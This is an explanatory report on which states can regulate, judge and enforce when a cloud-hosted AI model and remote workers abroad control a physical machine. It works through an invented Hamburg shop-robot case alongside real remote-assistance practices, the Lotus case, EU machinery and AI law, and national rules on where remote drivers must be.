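# Jurisdiction and accountability when cloud-hosted AI acts physically in another country

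## How an AI in one country moves a machine in another

Cloud-hosted AI is an AI model that runs in a data centre and sends its decisions over a network to a machine, such as a shop robot, a car, a drone or a surgical arm. The machine can be in a different country from the data centre. Eloise Matheson, a robotics engineer at the particle-physics laboratory CERN, says in Shadow Robot's *Teleoperations & Robotics* (2025), a write-up of a specialists' roundtable, that cloud-based control lets people operate robots from anywhere in the world. Courts, police forces and regulators each work mainly inside one country's borders, so when a machine hurts somebody, or a government wants to inspect or stop it, part of what controls the machine may be beyond their reach.

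Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, things and events. Two terms help identify which states have it. The country of operation is where the machine physically acts. A controlling country is any other country where the model runs, its provider is based or a remote worker is located. One machine may have several controlling countries.

### The Hamburg robot

The rest of this report uses one invented case. A company in Osaka makes a shelf-stocking robot, and a supermarket in Hamburg buys one in January 2027. A US company's AI model, running in a data centre in Virginia, directs the robot. Contractors in Manila help when the model cannot handle a task. In March 2027 the robot injures a customer, who loses €200,000 as a result. Germany is the country of operation, and the United States and the Philippines are controlling countries. Japan is neither, although the Osaka company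 will matter a good deal in deciding who pays.

Most of this arrangement already exists. Telexistence, a Tokyo startup, has put shelf-stocking robots in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores, according to a report by the news site Rest of World, excerpted in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. Around 60 people in a Manila office monitor the robots. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and recovers it with joysticks. These recoveries take up about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot's summary under the same headline. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) recounts that the Manila firm, Astro Robotics, began as a way to use Philippine labour in Japan without moving the workers there.

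Unlike the Hamburg robot, whose main model runs across the Atlantic, the Japanese robots carry some of their AI on board. NVIDIA, the chipmaker whose hardware they use, says the models that recognise drinks run on a computer inside the robot, while the cloud stores sales data that help decide which drinks to restock first.

### One movement, link by link

The control chain is made up of the people and systems between a decision and the machine's movement: the onboard software, network, model, remote worker and owner. Suppose the supermarket has assigned the robot to the drinks aisle, where it has to lift a bottle of juice from a crate to a shelf.

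*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a typical setup for a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Software on the robot keeps the latest images from an overhead camera and two wrist cameras, along with the robot's state. At a set rate, it sends this data and the instruction over a network to a server. The server runs the model and returns an "action chunk", a short sequence of movements. Software on the robot then uses the measured delay to work out at which step the chunk should take effect, and blends it into the motion already under way. A separate process sends commands to the motors one at a time, at a steady rate, so the arm does not stall while waiting for the next reply.

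The chunks are needed because of latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), a survey, breaks down the timing for a two-armed robot whose model runs on a cloud processor. At ten control cycles a second, each cycle has 100 milliseconds. The model takes 70 to 80 of them, and moving the images around locally takes at least another 1.5 to 3, which leaves about 17 to 29 milliseconds for the network. Hamburg is about 6,500 km from northern Virginia, and light in optical fibre takes about 65 milliseconds to make the round trip. A robot in Hamburg that waited for a new answer from Virginia before every step could therefore not run at ten cycles a second.

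Google's robotics model of March 2025 got round the problem by splitting the work between the cloud and the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that the large part of the model ran in the cloud and produced output in under 160 milliseconds, which a smaller "decoder" on the robot's own computer turned into movements. The full process from image to action took about 250 milliseconds. Because each output covered several movements, the robot could still act on 50 commands a second.

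Smooth motion can still be out of date, though. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that in all such systems, a reply from the cloud is based on the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. The connection can also slow down or lose data. In 250 milliseconds, a customer walking at an ordinary pace covers about 35 centimetres. The Hamburg robot therefore has an onboard safety layer just before the motors, which can limit the force of a movement or block it altogether, whatever command arrives from Virginia.

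Suppose the bottle has toppled behind the crate and the model's confidence in its next move drops too low. The system sends a request and a video feed to a contractor in Manila, who may take over the arm directly (remote driving) or advise the model, which still decides how to move (remote assistance). People can work with longer delays than a motor controller can. The specialists at the Shadow Robot roundtable put the practical limit for direct control at a delay of two or three seconds, after which an operator does better to point at an object and let the robot work out the detailed movements.

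### What stays on the machine and what runs in the cloud

Tasks that must run fast, or must run even when the network fails, usually stay on the machine. These include reading the cameras, driving the motors, limiting force and stopping. Heavy computation goes to the cloud, because a robot with limited weight and battery power has trouble carrying the processors that a model with billions of parameters needs.

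In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a family of robot models that includes both a cloud model and a local one (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The cloud model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes. Google DeepMind supplies it to other companies through a programming interface and requires no particular hardware (Google DeepMind, 2026). A developer streams video to the model and lists the robot's lower-level controls as tools the model can call. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also reports tests in which a remote human operator took the place of those controls. The local model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, runs on the robot itself and turns images and instructions into movements without a network connection.

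ER 2 and On-Device 2 are different models. ER 2 plans, and On-Device 2 moves the arms. A buyer could combine them, with the planning done abroad and the movement controlled at home. Choosing the local model also means giving up some ability. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists weak performance on tasks unlike the model's training data as a known limitation, and only selected testers can use the model. A regulator cannot tell from the brand name of a robot's AI which country the robot's decisions come from.

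Knowing that a robot has a safety function also does not tell us where that function runs. ER 2 can detect a person who comes too close and bring the robot to a safe stop, but a stop triggered by a cloud model needs a working connection. For the on-robot model, Google DeepMind recommends layers of safety: a reasoning model to judge whether an action is sensible, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and manage force, and safety mechanisms in the hardware. If the Virginia link fails mid-movement, the Hamburg customer can rely only on the layers inside the robot.

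### The three powers of a state

Whether Germany "has jurisdiction" over the Hamburg robot may refer to any of three powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes their definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, in particular through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance.

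A state's powers to make rules, judge cases and enforce the law have different limits when a case crosses a border. Germany could pass a rule on how shop robots must behave near customers and apply it to a model in Virginia. A Hamburg court could rule that the US company had broken it. German officers could seize the robot in the supermarket, but they could not enter the Virginia data centre and seize the server.

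The classic authority for this asymmetry is the *Lotus* case, which arose from a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas off Lesbos. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him and tried him for manslaughter, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it.

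In 1927 the Court found for Turkey. It held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. A warship at the scene, for example, could not lawfully have sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to investigate. But the Court also held that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to extend their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to what people do abroad, provided they exercise that jurisdiction at home. Demons had stood on a French ship, but the deaths occurred on a Turkish one, which the Court treated like Turkish territory. Turkey could try him because he had come into port.

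The analogy to the *Lotus* case holds well for the injury itself, with Virginia in the place of the *Lotus* and the supermarket aisle in the place of the *Boz-Kourt*. A decision in one country causes an injury in another, and Germany does not need to treat a ship as its territory because the aisle is on German soil. The analogy is weaker for enforcement. Turkey could arrest the French officer because the *Lotus* came into a Turkish port, but nobody in Virginia or Manila has to enter Germany.

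The judges in the 1927 *Lotus* case split six to six, and the President's casting vote decided it. In *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, the American judge explained that he dissented only over a separate Turkish provision and agreed with the majority that the flag state did not have the sole right to prosecute after a collision. States later reversed the outcome for collisions on the high seas by treaty. Article 97 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserves such prosecutions to the flag state or the accused person's own state. States' general freedom to make rules about conduct abroad has also shrunk. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by European and Chinese experts, concludes that a state now needs a basis for such a rule, normally some link between itself and what it regulates. It also finds that the ban on exercising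 power in another state's territory still stands.

Under objective territoriality, a state may regulate an act that begins abroad and is completed on its own soil. Van Benthem and colleagues count injuries to persons among the results that qualify, so an injured customer is a very strong link. Germany therefore has little need for the more disputed "effects" principle, which covers conduct with substantial consequences in a country but no element of the offence there. That principle developed in fields such as competition law, and its threshold remains unclear.

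Germany's claim does not exclude anyone else's. The United States can regulate a model that runs on its territory and a company it considers American, and the Philippines can regulate the contractors. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* notes that customary international law has no rule for ranking such claims. The Restatement's 1987 edition held that states must weigh their interests against one another's, but the current edition rejects that as a duty of international law. Ryngaert agrees that custom does not require the weighing, but argues that a duty to act reasonably may still follow from general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality. Even if he is right, the claim of the country where the accident happened would not automatically prevail.

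Far fewer countries can enforce their laws in such a case. Officers may investigate or make arrests in another country only if that country consents, according to the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for judges. Likewise, the United States may not seize assets abroad to satisfy a US judgment, even if its courts had jurisdiction over the case. If a German court awarded the Hamburg customer €200,000, Germany could not seize assets in Virginia to collect it.

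### Private claims, regulation and criminal law

One accident can lead to three kinds of legal process, and the border affects them differently. The customer's demand for €200,000 is a private claim, which can be made against the supermarket, the Osaka company, the US company or several of them at once. The rules called conflict of laws decide which country's courts hear a private dispute and which country's law they apply, so a court in one country can end up deciding a case under another country's law. Under regulation, public authorities may require a permit, order the robot off the shop floor or fine a company, even if nobody has been hurt. Criminal law is used to punish, and a prosecutor in Hamburg might ask whether some person negligently caused the injury. Courts do not ordinarily enforce another country's regulatory or criminal rules the way they apply its law to a private claim,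 so a German regulator or prosecutor who needs something done in Virginia has to seek American cooperation.

After the accident, German authorities can have the robot removed from the supermarket the same afternoon, but they may still not know why the arm moved. A system like the one in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* records the time of each sensor reading and the origin of each action, which an investigator would want to see, but a copy of those records might not be kept in Hamburg. If the system sent a request for help, it went to a contractor in Manila. If the fault lies in the model, the same model may also control robots in other shops, and the controls for correcting it or switching it off everywhere may be in Virginia, where a German officer has no power to use them.

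## Finding out who controls the machine, and from where

A German inspector who has taken the robot out of the supermarket has only one part of the system that controls it. To find the rest, the inspector must list every component and person between a decision and the motors, along with the country each one is in. A careful buyer will ask for the same list before signing the contract, while the seller still has a reason to provide it.

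### Mapping the control chain

The motors are the place to start, because every command has to arrive there, whichever country it came from.

1. Trace the commands backwards. Find what sends the motors their commands, then what sends instructions to that component, and carry on until the trail ends at a model or a person.
2. Record the country and employer of each link, including backup sites. A contractor's worker in one country may be acting for a company in another.
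3. Record what each link can command, in physical terms. "Supports the robot" is too vague to be useful, while "can move the arm at up to 25 centimetres a second" is an answer.
4. Record what each link can veto, and what information it has when it does so.
5. Find out what happens when the link drops out, if possible by disconnecting it in an empty aisle and watching.
6. Compare the answers with the machine's logs and network traffic, which may also reveal undisclosed data transmission. Date the map, and redo it after a software update or a change of contractor.

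Suppose the inspector gets these answers for the Hamburg robot:

| Link | Country | Who runs it | Can command | Can veto | If it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard software | Germany | The supermarket, using the Osaka company's software | The motors | Any movement with too much force | The robot stops |
| Network | Germany, the US, the Philippines and any country the traffic crosses | Telecoms companies | Nothing | Nothing, though it can delay or lose a command | The robot finishes the short movement it has already received, then stops |
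| Model | United States | The US company, in Virginia | Short sequences of movements | A worker's advice, but not a worker's direct control | The robot stops and cannot ask Manila for help |
| Remote worker | Philippines | A Manila contractor, acting for the US company | The arm, by joystick, or a suggestion to the model | The model's movements, while using the joystick | The robot waits for another worker or for shop staff |
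| Owner | Germany | The supermarket | Which aisle to stock, and when | Everything, by switching the robot off | The robot carries on with its last assignment |

A list of addresses would contain only the first three columns. The other columns show the inspector that a worker in Manila can move the arm without approval from the model. Only software inside the robot can block such a command, unless someone switches the robot off. The table has no row for the Osaka company because it sends the robot no commands after the sale.

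### Remote driving and remote assistance

Companies care whether their staff count as remote drivers or remote assistants, because a location rule or criminal offence may cover drivers but not assistants.

*Remote Driving* (2023), advice to the British government from the Law Commission of England and Wales, distinguishes assisting a self-driving car from driving it by who makes the decisions. A person who plots a new path around roadworks, or identifies an object that the car cannot, is assisting, provided the car makes its own decision about a safe path. If the car simply carries out the instruction, the person is driving.

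The Law Commission defines "driver" broadly. The term includes anyone who steers, brakes, releases a brake or accelerates, and anyone who watches the road in order to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention, even before they touch a control. The advice cites a case in which a court convicted a drunk man of driving under the influence after he released the parking brake and rolled 30 feet in a car with the steering locked and no keys in the ignition.

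In practice, it can be hard to distinguish advising a vehicle from driving it remotely. TRL, a transport research organisation, told the Law Commission that "advising" a car to make an emergency stop would look very similar to braking. Oxbotica, a self-driving software company, argued that in many modern cars even the person behind the wheel only advises electronic systems, which then work the brakes. The Academy of Robotics suggested that a remotely driven vehicle always carries out the path it receives, whereas advice is one option for the vehicle's software to evaluate. This test is helpful, but "always" is too strong, since automatic emergency brakes already overrule human drivers. The Law Commission accepted that the distinction is a matter of fact and degree, which a court would have to settle case by case.

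It therefore recommended a single licence for organisations that operate self-driving vehicles using both activities. Companies would not have to apply twice, and many of the practical problems, such as connections, training and rest breaks, are the same for both. Regulators could also act against an unsafe operation without first proving whether somebody was driving or assisting at a given moment. The difference would still matter to individual workers, because a driver can face charges from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving, while an assistant can face far fewer, such as gross negligence manslaughter in very serious cases.

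The test in the British advice on road vehicles works well enough for a shop robot, though the advice does not bind a German court. The Manila worker is assisting if they mark the fallen bottle on a screen and the model plans how to grasp it, but driving if they push a joystick and the arm follows. One person may do both within a minute, so the inspector needs a log of which mode was active and when.

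### What seven companies told a senator

Outsiders know little about how much remote workers do in a working fleet. On 3 February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven self-driving vehicle companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked each company 14 questions about its remote workers, including where they were, how often they intervened and how long signals took to reach them. His office followed up with the companies and reported its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

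None of the seven companies disclosed how often its workers intervene. Only Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, used workers abroad. Tesla's workers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), which Tesla describes as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody can drive them remotely, according to its reply to the senator, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

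Waymo wrote in its letter of 17 February that about 70 workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. About half of the workers are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in two Philippine cities, where Waymo oversees them through outside vendors. The Philippine workers hold local driving licences and are trained on the road rules where the cars drive. A US team handles collisions and other emergencies. If one centre has an outage, its work passes automatically to another, so the country from which a car is being helped can change without anyone at the roadside knowing.

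Waymo's central claim is that these workers only advise the car, which stays in charge of the driving. When the car sends a request for help, a worker answers, and the car uses or rejects the answer. Waymo adds that the car resolves the vast majority of these requests before an answer arrives.

One tool described in the letter fits this account badly. A specially trained US worker can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. If the car simply carries out the prompt, the worker is driving under the Law Commission's test. A 2022 EU regulation is more permissive. After an automated safety stop, it allows a remote worker to ask the car to move at up to 6 km/h and still treats the automated system as the driver.

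In letters like these, a company commits publicly to an account of where its workers are, who employs them and what controls they have, and an investigator can hold it to that account later. The letters are much weaker evidence of how the system behaves on the road. Waymo and May Mobility withheld as confidential how often workers intervene, details of any incidents in which remote assistance played a part, and their internal rules. Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but it gave no total, so the figures don't show how often its cars need help. Tesla gave a 2 mph limit for taking control in one answer but required the car to be stationary in another. An investigator would need a test or the logs to find out which is right.

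### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Three weeks before he wrote to them, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, had followed dangerous advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

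On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The car was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop, and it sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

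The worker did not steer, brake or accelerate, so Waymo can fairly call this advice. But the car had stopped correctly, and it set off again after a one-word answer. The car could reject the answer, but that was of little use, presumably because it was unsure about the fact it had asked about. The Hamburg robot's safety layer has a similar weakness. It can block a movement that uses too much force, but if a Manila worker wrongly reports that there is no hand behind the crate, it cannot check.

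Markey's office asked whether the worker in the Austin case held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The NTSB placed the worker in Novi, Michigan, so the case is not evidence against using staff abroad. A delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to explain why the worker misread a stationary bus.

Remote workers may not be the main cause of such violations, either. Waymo finished installing a software fix for the school bus problem in November 2025. A year later, the US vehicle safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Because Waymo withheld its intervention figures, outsiders cannot tell how many of those incidents involved a worker's answer and how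 many the software alone caused.

Assistance can also include moving a car after a crash. The NTSB reported that when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a worker in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

### How far a machine moves during the delay

Waymo reported a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its US workers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 2.1 metres before a picture reaches a US worker and 3.5 metres before it reaches one in the Philippines. If the reply from the Philippines takes as long to come back, the car moves nearly 7 metres in total, not counting the time the worker takes to think.

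Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than the network route, noting that its US centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that the higher overseas figure undermines the argument. Both have a point. The Philippines is roughly 11,000 km from California, a distance light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel in optical fibre. Distance therefore accounts for around half of the extra 100 milliseconds, and better routing or equipment might reduce the rest.

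Delays of this size are a serious problem for remote driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Transmission is only a small part of the wait for a remote assistant's answer. Waymo puts the average time for a full answer at "a matter of seconds", and a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds. At that speed, a worker in Arizona could no more prevent a collision than one in the Philippines, and Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car.

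Delay matters far less for an indoor robot. If the Hamburg arm moves at 25 centimetres a second, it travels about 4 centimetres in 150 milliseconds and 6 in 250. That is still enough to trap a finger against a shelf, and a customer walking past covers more than five times that distance in the same time. So even for a slow robot, protection against collisions with people has to be in the shop.

### Shop robots with helpers in Manila

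The closest real match for the Hamburg robot is the Telexistence shelf-stocker in Japan. The number of Astro Robotics staff controlling robots in Japan has about doubled, from just over 30 in 2023, according to Manila Bulletin, to 60 more recently. Slashdot reports that they earn $250 to $315 a month. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports that one operator supervises up to 50 robots, which is close to Waymo's ratio of cars to workers. Ratios like these work only while few machines need help at once, so a buyer should ask how long a robot waits when a fault affects many shops at the same time.

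Estimates of how often the robots need help differ. NVIDIA says they restock on their own more than 98% of the time. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which draws on Rest of World's reporting, says they falter about 4% of the time. If both percentages count drinks, a robot that moved 1,000 drinks a day would need help fewer than 20 times by NVIDIA's figure and about 40 times by Outsource Accelerator's.

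The convenience store chain FamilyMart plans to start installing the robots in all its Japanese stores in 2027, according to the SoraNews24 article *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026). The article quotes an anonymous online commenter who claimed to have worked with the robot and complained that it often went wrong, and that each time they had to use an iPad or call someone. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a shop assistant with a tablet may be part of the chain of control, which is easy to overlook. An inspector in Hamburg should ask the supermarket's staff what they do when the robot gets stuck and whom they call.

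## Getting permission for robots and remotely driven cars

No official has to approve the Hamburg robot before the supermarket switches it on. For most machinery, EU law leaves the maker to check its own design and declare that it meets the safety requirements. The authorities step in later if something looks wrong. Governments are much stricter about remotely driven cars. Germany requires two official approvals for each car and requires the person steering it to be in Germany.

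### What the Osaka company must do before the sale

The main law for the robot is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, the month the supermarket buys its robot. Dealers may still sell a robot that complied with the old directive and reached the EU market before the 20th. Suppose the Hamburg robot reached the market on the 25th, so the new rules apply in full.

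CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint position from part of the industry, asked for more time in January and raised the concern that companies might interpret and apply some of the new requirements differently. The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 without granting the delay. In August, the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Irish document that reprints the British government's analysis of the change, still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

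Before the sale, the Osaka company must assess the robot's risks, design it to meet the regulation's safety requirements and compile a technical file. It then draws up a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and puts its name and contact address on the robot. It must keep the file for at least ten years. Authorities can demand the source code or programming logic in the file if they need it to check the robot's safety, but the file may contain little about a model that another company runs in Virginia.

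The Osaka manufacturer cannot avoid these duties by shipping the robot without its AI, because an assembly that lacks only the software for its intended task already counts as machinery. The US company also has a manufacturer's duties if it separately sells software in the EU that performs a safety function, such as detecting people in the robot's path. If its model only controls which bottle the robot lifts and how, the company probably has no such duties under this regulation.

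Makers can assess most machines themselves. According to the Department for the Economy document, outside assessment is always compulsory only for a short list of products, including safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The maker in Osaka can assess the robot's force limiter alone if it is fixed software, but an independent body has to check it if it keeps learning in the shop. It is less clear what happens when a model in Virginia performs the safety function and the US company retrains it every few weeks. One entry on the list covers only systems embedded in the machine, which doesn't seem to describe a model running in a data centre on another continent.

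### Who answers for the robot in Europe

If a German dealer brings the robot into the EU, the dealer is its importer. An importer must put its own name and address on the robot, check that the maker has done the assessment, and warn the authorities if the robot turns out to be dangerous. If the supermarket orders the robot directly from Osaka for its own use, there may be no importer.

The maker can also appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that answers to the authorities on its behalf. The Machinery Regulation makes this optional, but the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance requires a business established in the EU to take responsibility for machinery sold there. An authorised representative keeps the documents, supplies information on request and cooperates with the authorities on removing risks. The maker in Osaka remains responsible for designing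 a safe robot. A German inspector can contact the representative, but the representative has no control over the model in Virginia unless a contract provides for it.

### What a supervisor in Manila may do

Under the European Union's machinery rules, a robot that travels between aisles and keeps people safe without constant human attention would count as autonomous mobile machinery. Its remote supervisor may stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position, but only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or on a screen. Where the rules call for a supervisory function, the robot must not be able to run while that function is inactive. If a supervisor in Manila oversees a robot in Hamburg, an outage in Manila could therefore halt the robot unless someone else can take over supervision.

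Picking up a toppled bottle with a joystick is not on the list of things a supervisor may do. Osaka would probably have to design this as a separate operating mode, under the rules for remote-controlled machines. Such a machine must stop automatically if the person driving it loses control or an expected signal does not arrive within a set time. While the Manila worker is using the joystick, no other control position may command the robot, except to stop it.

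The robot must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor has ordered the movement, and a failed wireless connection must not create a hazard. A stop command from Virginia therefore must not be the customer's only protection in Osaka.

These provisions deal with what the supervisor can see and do, and none of them requires the supervisor to be in Germany. The regulation provides for limiting control to predetermined locations where safety requires it, but an office in Manila could be one of them.

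Germany might find it hard to add a rule on where the remote workers for shop robots must sit. Member states may not block the sale or first use of a compliant machine on grounds the regulation already covers. They may set rules to protect people while a machine is in use, as long as those rules do not require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation. A German ministry could argue that its location rule is about use, and Osaka could reply that the regulation already covers remote supervision. The regulation's text does not make clear which argument is right.

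### How far the AI Act reaches into Virginia

The EU's AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, according to the text reproduced by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws. It also applies when the output of such a company's system is "used in the Union". The definition of an AI system quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* includes outputs that can influence physical environments. A command computed in Virginia that moves a robot arm in Hamburg looks like a clear example, so the US company would have trouble arguing that the Act doesn't apply to it.

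However, very few of the Act's duties follow from this. The heaviest ones apply to "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a list of products for which only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

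The Hamburg robot injures its customer in March 2027, well before the Act's high-risk rules for AI in products apply. Those rules would not have applied by March even without the amendment, because the old timetable set them for August 2027.

Even after 2028, the Virginia model may escape. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it meets two conditions:

- **It is a safety component.** Either its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or its failure would endanger people or property. The Omnibus's preamble states that AI meant solely for automation has no safety function. The British government's analysis concludes that such AI is therefore not high-risk, which seems too quick. A model that steers an arm among shoppers could endanger them by failing, whatever its purpose.
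- **The machine belongs to a category that requires outside assessment.** A shelf-stocking robot does not, unless it contains something on the list, such as a safety function that keeps learning.

The robot falls outside the strict rules because it does not meet the second condition, and the British government expects relatively few machines to meet both at present. The model that chooses every movement can therefore be exempt because a simpler program on the robot is responsible for safety. That is reasonable only if the simpler program can prevent serious injuries on its own, and the Hamburg robot's force limiter cannot always do so.

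The change also affects the duty to appoint a local representative. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint one in the EU, but that duty is not among the articles that still apply to machinery or the requirements that the Commission has to carry over. Providers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to appoint a representative. If the Virginia model is too specialised to count as general-purpose, there may be nobody in Europe who answers to German officials for the model itself, even though somebody answers for the robot.

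### Three rules on where a remote driver must be

The Machinery Regulation does not cover ordinary motor vehicles, which have their own approval rules. Some governments have added, or considered adding, a location rule, which legally requires a remote worker or control equipment to be inside a given country.

| | Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice to the government, 2023 | In force since 1 December 2025 | Applies from 1 July 2028 |
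| Where the remote driver must be | The territory the new law covers | Germany | Anywhere in the United States |
| Where the control equipment must be | No separate rule | Germany | No rule |
| Way around it | An agreement with another country that makes enforcement possible | None in the location rule | None in the official summary |
| Remote assistants | Outside the ban | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

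The question came up in Britain because developers had raised the possibility of running control centres from countries such as Estonia and Belarus, partly to save money. The Law Commission thought that English courts could probably try a foreign driver for an offence on an English road, though this was untested. It was concerned about practical enforcement, because police could not breathalyse a driver in Belarus before the alcohol wore off, and inspectors could not visit the control centre to check whether drivers were getting their breaks. It recommended making it a crime to drive a vehicle on a British road from abroad, with exceptions for countries that have agreed to effective enforcement. Until then, it advised ministers to refuse trials the special orders they need if the driver would be abroad.

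The driver's distance matters little under this proposal. A driver in Northern Ireland could commit the crime if the new law did not extend there and ministers had made no exception, while a driver in Australia would not if Australia had signed a suitable agreement. According to the Law Commission's project page in August 2026, the government "will decide whether to accept our conclusions", but the page may be out of date.

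The German transport ministry's regulation, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), is already law and covers remotely driven cars, buses and lorries on public roads. The federal motor transport authority must approve each vehicle, and the state-level authority must approve the area where it will operate. Section 3 requires both the driver and the remote driving equipment to be physically in Germany.

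Moving a foreign team to Germany would not be enough, because each driver must be an employee of the vehicle's keeper, be at least 21 years old, and have held an EU, EEA or Swiss licence continuously for three years. A keeper that hired its remote drivers through an outside contractor would not meet these requirements, even if they all worked in Hamburg. A worker in Manila may move the robot's arm in the supermarket, but could not legally steer the shop's delivery van on the street outside.

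California's new law is looser. It requires remote drivers of autonomous vehicles to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid for the vehicle in California, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The drivers could therefore work from a centre in another state, such as Michigan.

The location rule does not mention remote assistants, although other parts of the law do. Manufacturers must have enough communications capacity for the largest possible number of simultaneous assistance or remote driving sessions. For commercial vehicles without manual controls, they must ensure that an assistant or a driver can put the vehicle into neutral for the emergency services. Since legislators took care to name both groups elsewhere, they evidently did not mean the location rule to cover assistants.

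Waymo's workers in the Philippines can therefore stay there as long as they only give advice. California's regulators will have to check this by examining the controls and logs, because every company with overseas staff now has a reason to call their work advice.

### Would a licence and a local office do the job?

Some companies told the Law Commission that a ban on remote driving from abroad was unnecessary. Starship, which makes delivery robots, suggested that the government license operators, make clear who is liable and perhaps require each company to keep some physical presence in Britain. Trilvee proposed licensing with extra training in British road signs and driving on the left, and clear liability in a country where Britain could take legal action. Most respondents disagreed and thought that driving from abroad should not be allowed on the roads until there were international agreements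 and standards.

Starship's proposal works well against a company that ignores fines. The Law Commission worried about foreign operators with no assets in Britain. A local licence holder would largely meet that concern if it had money or insurance, but not if it were only a nominal office with no funds. The regulator could also take away the licence, which may deter a company more than a fine. Germany already uses this kind of leverage alongside its location rule. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr regulation requires the vehicle's keeper to give the federal authority access to software and algorithms on request. In principle, a keeper could do that for a foreign control centre too, if its contract with the centre allowed it.

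It is harder to check whether a driver is drunk or exhausted. A local representative can send the police a shift record the next morning, but cannot give a driver in Manila a breath test. The licence could require alcohol tests before each shift and visits from private auditors, but the regulator would then be relying on the company's own records, or on an auditor the company pays, in the cases where the company has the most reason to hide what happened.

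A location rule excludes well-run foreign centres along with bad ones, and it does not make anyone better at the job. The worker who made the school bus error in Austin was in Michigan, so California's new rule would not have barred that worker even if it had covered assistants.

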